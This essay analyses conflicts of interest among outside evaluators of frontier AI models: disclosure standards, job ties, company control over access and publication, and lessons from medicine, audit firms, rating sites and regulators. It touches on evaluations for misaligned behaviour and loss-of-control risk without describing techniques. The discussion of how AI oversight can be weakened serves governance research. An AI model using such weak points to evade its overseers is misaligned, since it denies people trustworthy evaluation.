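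AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, and a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a frontier company would leave few people who could do the work. This argument explains why ties are common in the field, but it is a weaker defence of a particular choice, since METR could ask someone else to lead an investigation or replace an evaluator who wants a job at the company. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies, so these ties can reduce evaluators' influence even if they don't bias any results.

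### How AEF-1 treats conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for outside evaluations, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators complete for an evaluation. Three of its requirements bear directly on conflicts of interest:

- **2.2:** the company under evaluation did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
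- **2.3:** the evaluator publishes and follows a conflict of interest policy.
- **2.4:** the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Detailed questions under this heading ask about such things as shares and current jobs.

People involved with the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first article, in November 2026, by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman read the standard and published a second article on December 3, arguing that it is full of loopholes. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 nevertheless ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

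The most convincing criticism is that the AEF-1 checklist covers only current employment. Its question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors, so an evaluator who left the company last week or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points out that METR answered no in the assessment during which an evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic.

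METR's answer was accurate, and the loophole didn't hide the job talks, which Bak-Coleman knew about because METR had disclosed them in the same report. The loophole seems to have mattered more in the *Frontier Risk Report*, where METR's completed checklist omits the contributor's recent job at OpenAI. Requirement 2.4 is broad enough to cover a recent job at a company under evaluation, but the narrower question makes it easy to leave such a job out.

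Bak-Coleman is also right that requirement 2.2 mentions only the company under evaluation. Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaching the requirement, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that Anthropic held. American heart specialists apply a stricter rule to their medical guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations concerned. The Forum's letter of September 2026 partly closes the gap in requirement 2.2 by ruling out embedded evaluators that any frontier company owns or governs. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire would probably still be acceptable.

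Family ties are harder to write rules about. Transluce removes people from an evaluation if they, their spouse or a dependent has a significant financial interest in the developer, under a policy it designed to be consistent with AEF-1. A sibling with millions in shares would not trigger this rule. A spouse who sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but owned no shares might not trigger it either, although Transluce counts the foundation as an AI developer. Staff must still report potential conflicts, and Transluce can then remove them from the evaluation or check their work more closely.

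To show what the AEF-1 checklist could miss, Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator, Andy, who co-founded an AI company. Andy gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father, an investor in the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

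That may be so, but if Andy kept quiet he would clearly breach AEF-1's general duty, in 2.4, to disclose relevant conflicts. However, that duty lets Andy decide what is relevant, and people judge their own motives generously. If the checklist asked about job offers in the past year, he would have to lie to conceal one. Adding that question and one about past employment would take little effort and would fix much of what Bak-Coleman objects to.

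Longer questionnaires would do less to address Bak-Coleman's two remaining complaints, that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that evaluators depend on companies for future access. Transluce has shown that an evaluator can disclose at least some of its donors' connections. Disclosure does not help with the fear of losing access, because readers already know that every evaluator has it.

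### METR's "reasonable person" test

METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. METR then asks whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the result if METR published all this. The policy doesn't depend on a list of forbidden ties.

This test would catch job offers, siblings and old friendships that AEF-1's specific questions miss. It also sensibly accounts for each person's role, since someone who checked a chart's formatting had less chance to distort the findings than someone who wrote the conclusions.

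The job talks with Anthropic are a difficult case under METR's own test. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, so a single evaluator could have done a large share of the work. Many reasonable people would trust the assessment somewhat less, but whether they would trust it *materially* less depends on what the evaluator did and how closely colleagues checked it.

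It is also hard to tell which result would have pleased Anthropic, so an evaluator who hoped to work there would not have had an obvious number to aim for. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Investors might welcome fast progress shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, but regulators might find it alarming.

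A weakness of the test is that METR's staff have to guess what outsiders would think. Because they know their colleagues are honest, they may find it hard to imagine a stranger's suspicion. METR could instead give one group of outsiders an assessment that describes the conflicts in full, give another group the same assessment without that description, and compare how much each group trusts it.

Bak-Coleman applies METR's test to the whole field, asking whether the field's donors and career paths would reduce a reasonable person's trust. METR wrote the test for staff working on a particular risk assessment, so its policy doesn't commit METR to asking this about the field. But a reader who accepts the test for one employee's shares could reasonably ask why it shouldn't apply to the donors who pay everyone's salary.

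Both AEF-1 and METR rely heavily on disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that disclosing conflicts makes sources of bias more visible and easier to manage. But disclosure can backfire. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. Those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and participants didn't discount it enough. Public reports differ from private advice because critics such as Bak-Coleman can read them and complain, but disclosing a serious conflict still doesn't remove it.

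### How much sponsorship changes results

Too few comparable AI evaluations exist to measure how these ties affect results, but medicine has much better evidence. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that pools medical research. The papers compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

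The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The bias probably came in through choices that quality checks tend to miss, such as what to compare a drug with and how to describe a mediocre result. In AI, the equivalent would be a well-run test of the wrong danger, or a summary more favorable than the data justify.

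Manufacturers may pay mainly for trials of products they already expect to succeed, which could explain part of the gap. The evidence is also weakest on harm, where it would be most useful for AI safety. Only four papers compared findings about harm, and their pooled result was too uncertain to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

The 34% figure alone doesn't show how far to discount a sponsored endorsement. Suppose half of all testing is sound, and an independent reviewer praises 60% of the sound testing and 20% of the unsound, or 40% overall. A sponsored reviewer who gave praise 34% more often would praise about 54%. If praise rose by the same proportion for both kinds of testing, it would still be three times as likely for sound testing, and an undecided reader's confidence that the testing is sound should rise from 50% to 75%, just as with the independent reviewer. If all the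 extra praise went to unsound testing, the reader's confidence should rise only to 56%.

The medical evidence applies most directly to Accenture, which Anthropic pays. It applies less well to METR, which isn't sponsored by the companies but needs their permission to do its work. For Transluce, the closest comparison would be a medical charity whose donors work for drug companies.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of how evaluators, companies and funders influence one another. The simulation includes six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Language models can play the institutions, each of which sees only some of the information, and each run covers 40 simulated months. In principle, researchers could change who pays the evaluator, hold everything else fixed and see whether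 the scores change.

The main experiment addressed a different question, whether an evaluator should keep its test questions and scoring weights private. Keeping them private usually brought scores closer to what consumers experienced, but it widened the gap on a few tests. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a way to predict real institutions. Using it to study capture is also difficult because language models are trained on a great deal of writing about conflicts of interest, so one playing a compromised evaluator may simply reproduce the behavior people expect.

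### Whether the prospect of a job makes overseers lenient

An overseer who hopes to work in industry could win a job by treating a company leniently or by showing skill at catching offenders. Economists have found evidence of both.

DeHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied the careers of lawyers who handled civil cases over misleading accounts at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally obtained tougher outcomes than their colleagues, although some subgroups showed signs of leniency. A law firm that defends companies against the commission wants to hire someone who knows how to win these cases, and a lawyer can show this by winning them.

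*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that much of this generosity extended to other firms that might have hired them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared credit rating analysts' ratings with those other agencies gave the same companies. It found that before changing jobs, analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of the other companies they rated.

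The difference may be due to who does the hiring. The commission's lawyers mostly joined firms that valued their skill as opponents, while the examiners and analysts joined companies whose own applications or debts they had judged. A METR evaluator who discusses a job with Anthropic while assessing it is closer to the credit analyst. Frontier companies also hire people to find faults in their models, so a critical report could help a candidate, though it would be safer for the candidate if the report were about a different company.

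## Access and control over what evaluators may publish

An evaluator who owns no shares in a company, wants no job there and takes none of its money can still have a lot to lose. The company decides whether the evaluator will get access to its models again, and often has a say in what the evaluator may publish about them.

### From invitation to publication

An outside evaluation usually begins with an invitation, followed by a non-disclosure agreement, access, a draft, the company's review and publication. The company can limit criticism at every step, sometimes without requesting any changes to the report.

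A company can decide whether it is evaluated at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. METR's first embedded work at Anthropic, in March 2026, was a one-off in which one employee spent three weeks there. Plans for a follow-up were only tentative.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can also test an American model without permission once it is on sale, but by then the company has already decided to release it.

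A fixed schedule or agreed triggers, such as a serious incident, would take some of this choice away from companies, though the evaluator would still rely on the company to report an incident. Nuclear and food inspectors make unannounced visits, but AI companies would probably be less willing to accept these voluntarily, according to *Embedded Assessments*.

The evaluator then signs a non-disclosure agreement, before anyone knows what it will find. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look only for confidential information, and that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it also said that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public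 information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The informal understanding seems to have worked in June, when METR's overall verdict was fairly reassuring. It would matter much more after an alarming finding, when a company would also be most tempted to rely on its legal rights instead.

An agreement can also let a company withdraw silently. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each could have withdrawn this way before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers would never have heard about a fifth company that left, and such withdrawals could distort the published results. If ten companies joined a pilot, five got bad results, and four of those five withdrew, the public would read about six companies, only one of which did badly.

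Once the evaluator has signed, the company decides how much access to give. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time, and proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and they get little other information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and get comprehensive information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so companies and evaluators can easily disagree about what it means.

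Narrow access makes a report milder without anyone editing it, because evaluators have to say they could not determine things they might otherwise have reported as findings. When METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they couldn't query the OpenAI model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI agreed to extra visits when they had more questions, which extended the work from the planned two days on site to six, but the investigators still depended on that agreement.

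Evaluators may also soften the draft themselves. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected its judgment calls. It objected to relatively few of the redactions companies wanted and tried not to invite comparisons between them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

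A careful editor might cut such claims from any report, but METR may not have held flattering claims to the same standard. Leaving out comparisons probably hurt readers more, since a company has little reason to fear a report that doesn't show whether it did worse than its rivals. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the admission, which few organisations would have volunteered.

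When a company reviews an evaluator's report before publication, a right to correct errors is harmless, a right to redact secrets is usually defensible, and a right to approve the whole report gives the company a veto. A company can also avoid disputes over redactions by leaving evidence out of its own documents. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report with and without redactions and commented on what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

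Redactions may leave readers with a report's conclusion but not the reasons for it, as with METR's heavily redacted November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

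METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same redaction rights, disputed part of Anthropic's case even though Anthropic controlled the evidence. But outsiders who want to know whether METR or Anthropic is right have to trust one or the other.

### What the fear of losing access does

A simple model shows when this fear should keep an evaluator quiet. Suppose the evaluator has a damaging finding and values publishing it at B, which includes both the public benefit and its own reputation. If it publishes, there is a chance p that the company will exclude it from all future rounds of testing. Each round of access is worth a. The evaluator cares somewhat less about later rounds, so it multiplies the value of each by a discount factor d for every round it has to wait. All future access is then worth

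da + d²a + d³a + … = da / (1 − d)

and the evaluator publishes only if

B > p × da / (1 − d)

To illustrate with invented numbers, let p be 0.3, d be 0.8 and a be 1. Future access is then worth 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and the threshold is 0.3 times 4, or 1.2. The evaluator would suppress a finding worth 1, even though that equals the value of a whole round of access. If the law guaranteed access, p and the threshold would both be zero, and the evaluator would publish any finding with some value.

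The table varies one thing at a time. These figures are illustrations too.

| Situation | Threshold for publishing |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.2 |
| Access is worth three times as much per round | 3.6 |
| The company blocks half of the damaging findings that the evaluator tries to publish | 2.4 |
| The chance of exclusion falls to 0.05 | 0.2 |
| The law prevents exclusion, but there is a 0.3 chance that the company makes future access half as useful | 0.6 |
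| The law guarantees full access | 0 |

Embedding an evaluator makes its access more valuable, so the evaluator has more to lose by publishing criticism. Close access may still produce more criticism, because an evaluator with employee-like access should also find more serious problems. If access becomes three times as valuable and the typical finding becomes five times as valuable, the evaluator will publish more than before. But it will also suppress some findings that it would have published had it discovered them as an outsider.

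Blocking doubles the threshold because the evaluator risks its access each time it tries to publish but succeeds only half the time. The fear of losing access therefore deters evaluators more when the company also controls publication. A company that controls both access and publication may rarely need to use either power, so a record with few blocked reports could mean that the company is tolerant or that evaluators have learned what not to submit.

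Nobody knows the real value of p. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, but this shows only that p is above zero. Some evidence suggests that p is low for moderate criticism. In May 2026, METR published its view that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026), and five months later Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. But this is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do after a finding that could delay an important model.

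Public endorsement may even lower p. Anthropic has publicly endorsed METR as a credible evaluator, so dropping it after an unfavorable report would be embarrassing. A company that has never named its evaluators could drop one without anybody noticing.

A legal requirement for evaluation doesn't necessarily protect the evaluator. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. This guarantees access for some auditor, but a company that disliked one auditor's report might be able to hire another the following year. The threshold would reach zero only if the law protected the particular evaluator and stopped the company from answering the evaluator's questions slowly or unhelpfully.

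### The dispute over publication in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two anonymous people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

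According to these sources, the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and preventing evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the labs, said that judging a model's risk can require information that a lab considers crucial intellectual property.

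*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually just removed secret details. Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at some labs, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

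These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's description of its reviews matches the informal understanding METR described in June, but the underlying contract gave OpenAI much more power than it said it wanted. Practice may also have differed a lot between evaluators. Anthropic's explanation for its sign-off right is partly reasonable, since a newcomer may misread what it sees. But a right to correct mistakes would solve that problem, and the sign-off right would presumably cover Accenture, which Anthropic pays for its evaluations.

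Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) added that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

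These terms are much better than the ones METR had with OpenAI in June. Yet METR published its two Anthropic reports of November 5 under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact *any* non-public information. METR dates that exercise from August to October, so the broader rule probably came from an older agreement. The next few reports should show whether the October terms make a difference. If Anthropic again removes most of the best evidence, the categories are broader than they sound.

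OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors are more limited. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access. This looks to him like a retreat, though the pilot could still lead to full access.

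The four assessors also have quite different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as public scrutiny.

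Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the reports' conclusions, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under a stricter rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. But staff may know about problems they never wrote down, which an outsider could have trouble confirming independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers could learn a good deal from one refusal among twenty confirmations, but very little if OpenAI refused routinely.

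### How the terms compare with what evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter in September called for evaluators to have full editorial control. It would let companies redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It also called for limits on non-disclosure agreements, direct communication with company boards, protection from lawsuits and other retaliation, and funding that continues even if a company dislikes the evaluators' conclusions.

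*Embedded Assessments* makes similar recommendations in more detail. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and state whether any redactions matter to their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it plans to adopt. The table compares these proposals with the terms companies have granted.

| Terms | What the company can remove or block | What the evaluator can say about it |
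|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The post needed approval, and OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information | METR described the approval terms |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Any non-public information about the company, which could also leave silently | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR on Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
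| Anthropic's October terms for METR | Only information in narrow, preset categories | Whether the redactions are justified |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, plus unconfirmed statements by staff | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Only what would harm critical interests, and for a limited time | The terms, access, methods and findings |
| *Embedded Assessments* | Only narrowly defined sensitive information | Whether redactions matter to the conclusions |

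As written, Anthropic's October terms come close to the two proposals, and Apollo's terms on redactions are nearly as close. The largest remaining gap is protection for the evaluator. An evaluator with full editorial control over one report can still worry about whether there will be another. The secure funding that the Forum demands would help, but the evaluator would still need access to a model that only one company has.

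An evaluator can say whether redactions matter with little effort, and without that statement readers can't distinguish a report that lost a few customer names from one that lost its main argument. But the evaluator decides what counts as important, and METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that this judgment was subjective. Interesting details that supported the report's main claims were removed without any specific note. A stricter rule would require the evaluator to mark every redaction and say which ones matter.

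*Embedded Assessments* is less firm about exit clauses, which let a company stop publication altogether. It discusses them as a way to persuade reluctant companies to take part, provided that the public at least learns the purpose and dates of the evaluation, though elsewhere it argues for guarantees that companies cannot block findings. A visible exit is better than a silent one because readers can draw their own conclusions when a company withdraws. But a company with something serious to hide would probably withdraw anyway and accept the suspicion.

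The paper also suggests how an evaluator could escalate a serious finding that a company ignores. The evaluator would first report it to a senior employee formally responsible for safety and, if that failed, to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Exceptional cases would go to a government body. METR's public report on its March pilot at Anthropic describes no such formal procedure, although Anthropic acted quickly on some of the findings. *Embedded Assessments* concedes that companies may resist outside escalation as long as evaluations are voluntary. Escalation also lets an evaluator act on a finding it can't publish, which gives the company less control over the consequences of its redactions.

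### When secrecy protects security

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic argues that malicious actors could use some information relevant to its safety work, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. A full account of a company's safeguards could help someone get past them. Commercial secrets can also matter for safety, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research would help every developer, including careless ones. METR agrees that companies can reasonably check reports for sensitive intellectual property.

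Thieves can also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. In February, METR (2026) had described how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

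If a company fears that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, it has a much stronger reason to control what they take out of the building than to control their conclusions. *Embedded Assessments* suggests company laptops, limits on copying, logs of what evaluators open, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. It argues that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival. Working on site can also be safer than remote testing, which often means sending credentials over the internet.

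Some of the precautions Reuters described would weaken criticism. Employees are unlikely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a company observer listens. A rule against working at two labs at once would make an evaluator more dependent on the lab it had chosen and make companies harder to compare.

Harder cases arise when a trade secret is also evidence of risk. Competitors would value knowing how much AI speeds up a company's research, but the public also needs to know this if fast progress is dangerous. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. The field has no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so even an honest evaluator could be using a poor method. A financial auditor's short verdict is useful because accountants have agreed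 on how to check a company's books. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement, so their evidence is more important than their verdicts.

*Embedded Assessments* suggests that, in particularly serious cases, an evaluator could send a government body a largely unredacted report, including information withheld from the public. The government body could then judge the evidence without revealing it to competitors. This would work only if it had the expertise to understand the report and the independence to act on it.

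Evaluators could also check whether companies use secrecy to hide bad news. They would label each piece of evidence as favourable or unfavourable before the company's review, then publish how many of each kind the company had redacted. If a company redacted 10 of 20 favourable items and 18 of 20 unfavourable ones, readers would have reason for suspicion, though the unfavourable items might have contained more secrets. The labelling would sometimes be difficult, since METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. But competitors and attackers would learn almost nothing from the counts, so a company would find it hard to object to them on security grounds.

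## What happens when overseers review each other

Companies can make evaluators cautious by controlling their access and reports. When two organisations review each other, each can also answer criticism with criticism, or praise with praise. The best measurements of this come from websites where buyers and sellers rate one another, because these sites record millions of ratings and the order in which people left them.

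### Retaliation on eBay and Airbnb

Until 2007, the buyer and seller in an eBay sale could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 sales in seven countries. About 70% of traders left a rating. If the two sides had acted independently, both would have left one in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%.

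The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second, but only 0.35 when the buyer did. If the ratings matched only because a bad sale can annoy both sides, the correlation would be roughly the same in either order. Many sellers were evidently waiting for the buyer's rating and then replying in kind.

Both sides complained in only about 1% of the sales that both had rated. But the threat of retaliation seems to have kept many buyers quiet. In one American sample, 1.4% of buyers' ratings were not positive, while Dellarocas and Wood estimated in a separate study that eBay buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of their purchases. Roughly one dissatisfied buyer in twenty, then, seems to have complained publicly. Fear explains only part of this, because some of the others would never have bothered to report a mild disappointment.

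Bolton and colleagues then had 192 students trade in a simulated market under one of three systems. The first copied eBay's. In the second, neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own. The third added a detailed rating that only buyers could give and that sellers didn't see before rating the buyer. Under eBay's system, a seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality. Under the other two, the chance was about 80%, because buyers had become tougher on mediocre goods.

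Fewer people left ratings when the ratings were blind. The share of sellers who rated their buyers fell from about 60% to 34%. The one-way ratings largely avoided this drop, and traders got 27% more value from the market than under eBay's original system.

In 2007 eBay added anonymous one-way ratings and showed sellers only the averages. About 15% of buyers who gave a seller the lowest marks anonymously still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 47% of the buyers who gave the lowest marks and also complained publicly, but against only 0.4% of those who complained just in the anonymous rating.

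In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) analysed a randomised experiment in which Airbnb tried the blind system. In May and June 2014, some hosts and guests could read each other's reviews immediately, as before. Others could read them only once both had written a review or two weeks had passed since checkout (Boston University, *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*). Guests in the second group gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, probably because they could no longer retaliate against a critical host. Negative comments became 12% more common in guests' reviews and 17% more common in hosts' reviews.

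The overall effect was small, though. The share of guests' ratings that were five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and Fradkin and colleagues found no evidence that the franker reviews reduced the problem of poor hosts or guests on the site.

A second Airbnb experiment suggests that more dissatisfaction went unreported because people didn't write reviews than because they feared retaliation. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes how Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who had gone many days without writing a review. The offer raised review rates by 70% and lowered the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. The paper also describes Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, where 80.7% of public ratings were at least 4.75 out of 5 by 2014. Clients felt bad about harming a freelancer's livelihood. Private feedback, which did less harm, didn't rise in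 the same way.

Overseers who review each other could be too mild out of kindness as well as fear of retaliation. Keeping reviews hidden until both sides have finished would reduce only the fear. Both motives may also be stronger among overseers than among traders, who are mostly strangers and may never deal with each other again.

### Audit firms before and after Enron

From 1977 until the early 2000s, American audit firms reviewed one another's work under a programme run by their own profession. Every three years, each firm chose another firm to review it, and the reviewer's opinion was public.

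Deloitte had just finished reviewing Arthur Andersen in the autumn of 2001 when Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, collapsed. Deloitte extended its review to more of the work of Andersen's Houston office, which had handled Enron. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte criticised how Andersen documented some procedures and communicated with clients' audit committees, but still gave it a clean opinion overall. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*, Deloitte reviewed 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. Within a year Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

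A clean opinion on a firm's general controls doesn't mean that every audit was sound, so Deloitte could have been right about most of Andersen's work. But according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by CNN Money (2002), staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that reviewers of the five largest firms often recorded what the SEC staff considered major mistakes, then ignored them in the final assessment. If so, the reviewers could find the faults but were reluctant to let them affect the verdict.

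Other evidence is more favorable to peer review. In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after clean peer review opinions and lost them after critical ones, which suggests that clients considered the opinions informative.

In 2002, Congress replaced the peer review programme for auditors of public companies with inspections by a new independent regulator. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that the regulator used peer reviews to identify weaker firms for its first inspections, so it too thought they were useful. They also argued that the public knew less about differences between firms after the reform. The law keeps the regulator's criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

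In a more direct comparison published in 2012, the accounting scholar Divya Anantharaman compared peer reviewers' opinions with the new inspectors' reports on the same firms. Inspectors reported faults at many firms that had passed peer review. Peer reviewers' leniency may explain some of this gap, but they judged a firm's whole system of controls, while inspectors listed errors in particular audits. A firm with decent controls can still make errors. An LSE blog post on this research notes that people often describe the reform as giving up expertise for independence, since state inspectors may know less about accounting than other auditors.

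The number of possible reviewers could explain much of the conflict between these findings. A small audit firm had hundreds, most of which it would never deal with again. Only four other firms had the scale and experience to review Andersen, and each of them needed a reviewer too. Frontier AI companies are in much the same position as the big audit firms.

### Friends and strangers at the United Nations

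Since 2008, the UN's member states have examined one another's human rights records in the Universal Periodic Review. Each state comes up for review about every four and a half years. Other states ask questions and make recommendations, and the state under review decides which recommendations to accept. A recommendation can call for a specific reform or merely encourage the government to continue its existing efforts.

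In the first round, speaking time was short and states had to sign up early, so states friendly to the government under review could fill the list and use the time to praise it. The UN later divided the time among all the states that wanted to speak, which stopped friendly states from crowding out critics but didn't make the friendly states more critical.

Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten measured this favouritism in *The relational politics of shame* (2018) and found that states were more lenient towards their strategic partners. But when partners did criticise, governments accepted their recommendations more often than nearly identical ones from states with weaker ties. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act, and partners may have learned in private what a government was willing to promise. Even so, the result suggests that close ties make criticism rarer but more persuasive.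 Anthropic might likewise listen more carefully to METR than to a declared sceptic who made the same complaint.

Terman and Voeten's main result is about political friendship. It doesn't show that states repay gentle reviews in kind, the way many eBay sellers repaid praise.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before 2011 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants from inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In June 2007, at Japan's invitation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought a team that included foreign regulators to Tokyo for about a week to review NISA. The team judged that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested that the law could make this clearer. It also advised Japan to clarify the division of work between NISA and a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission.

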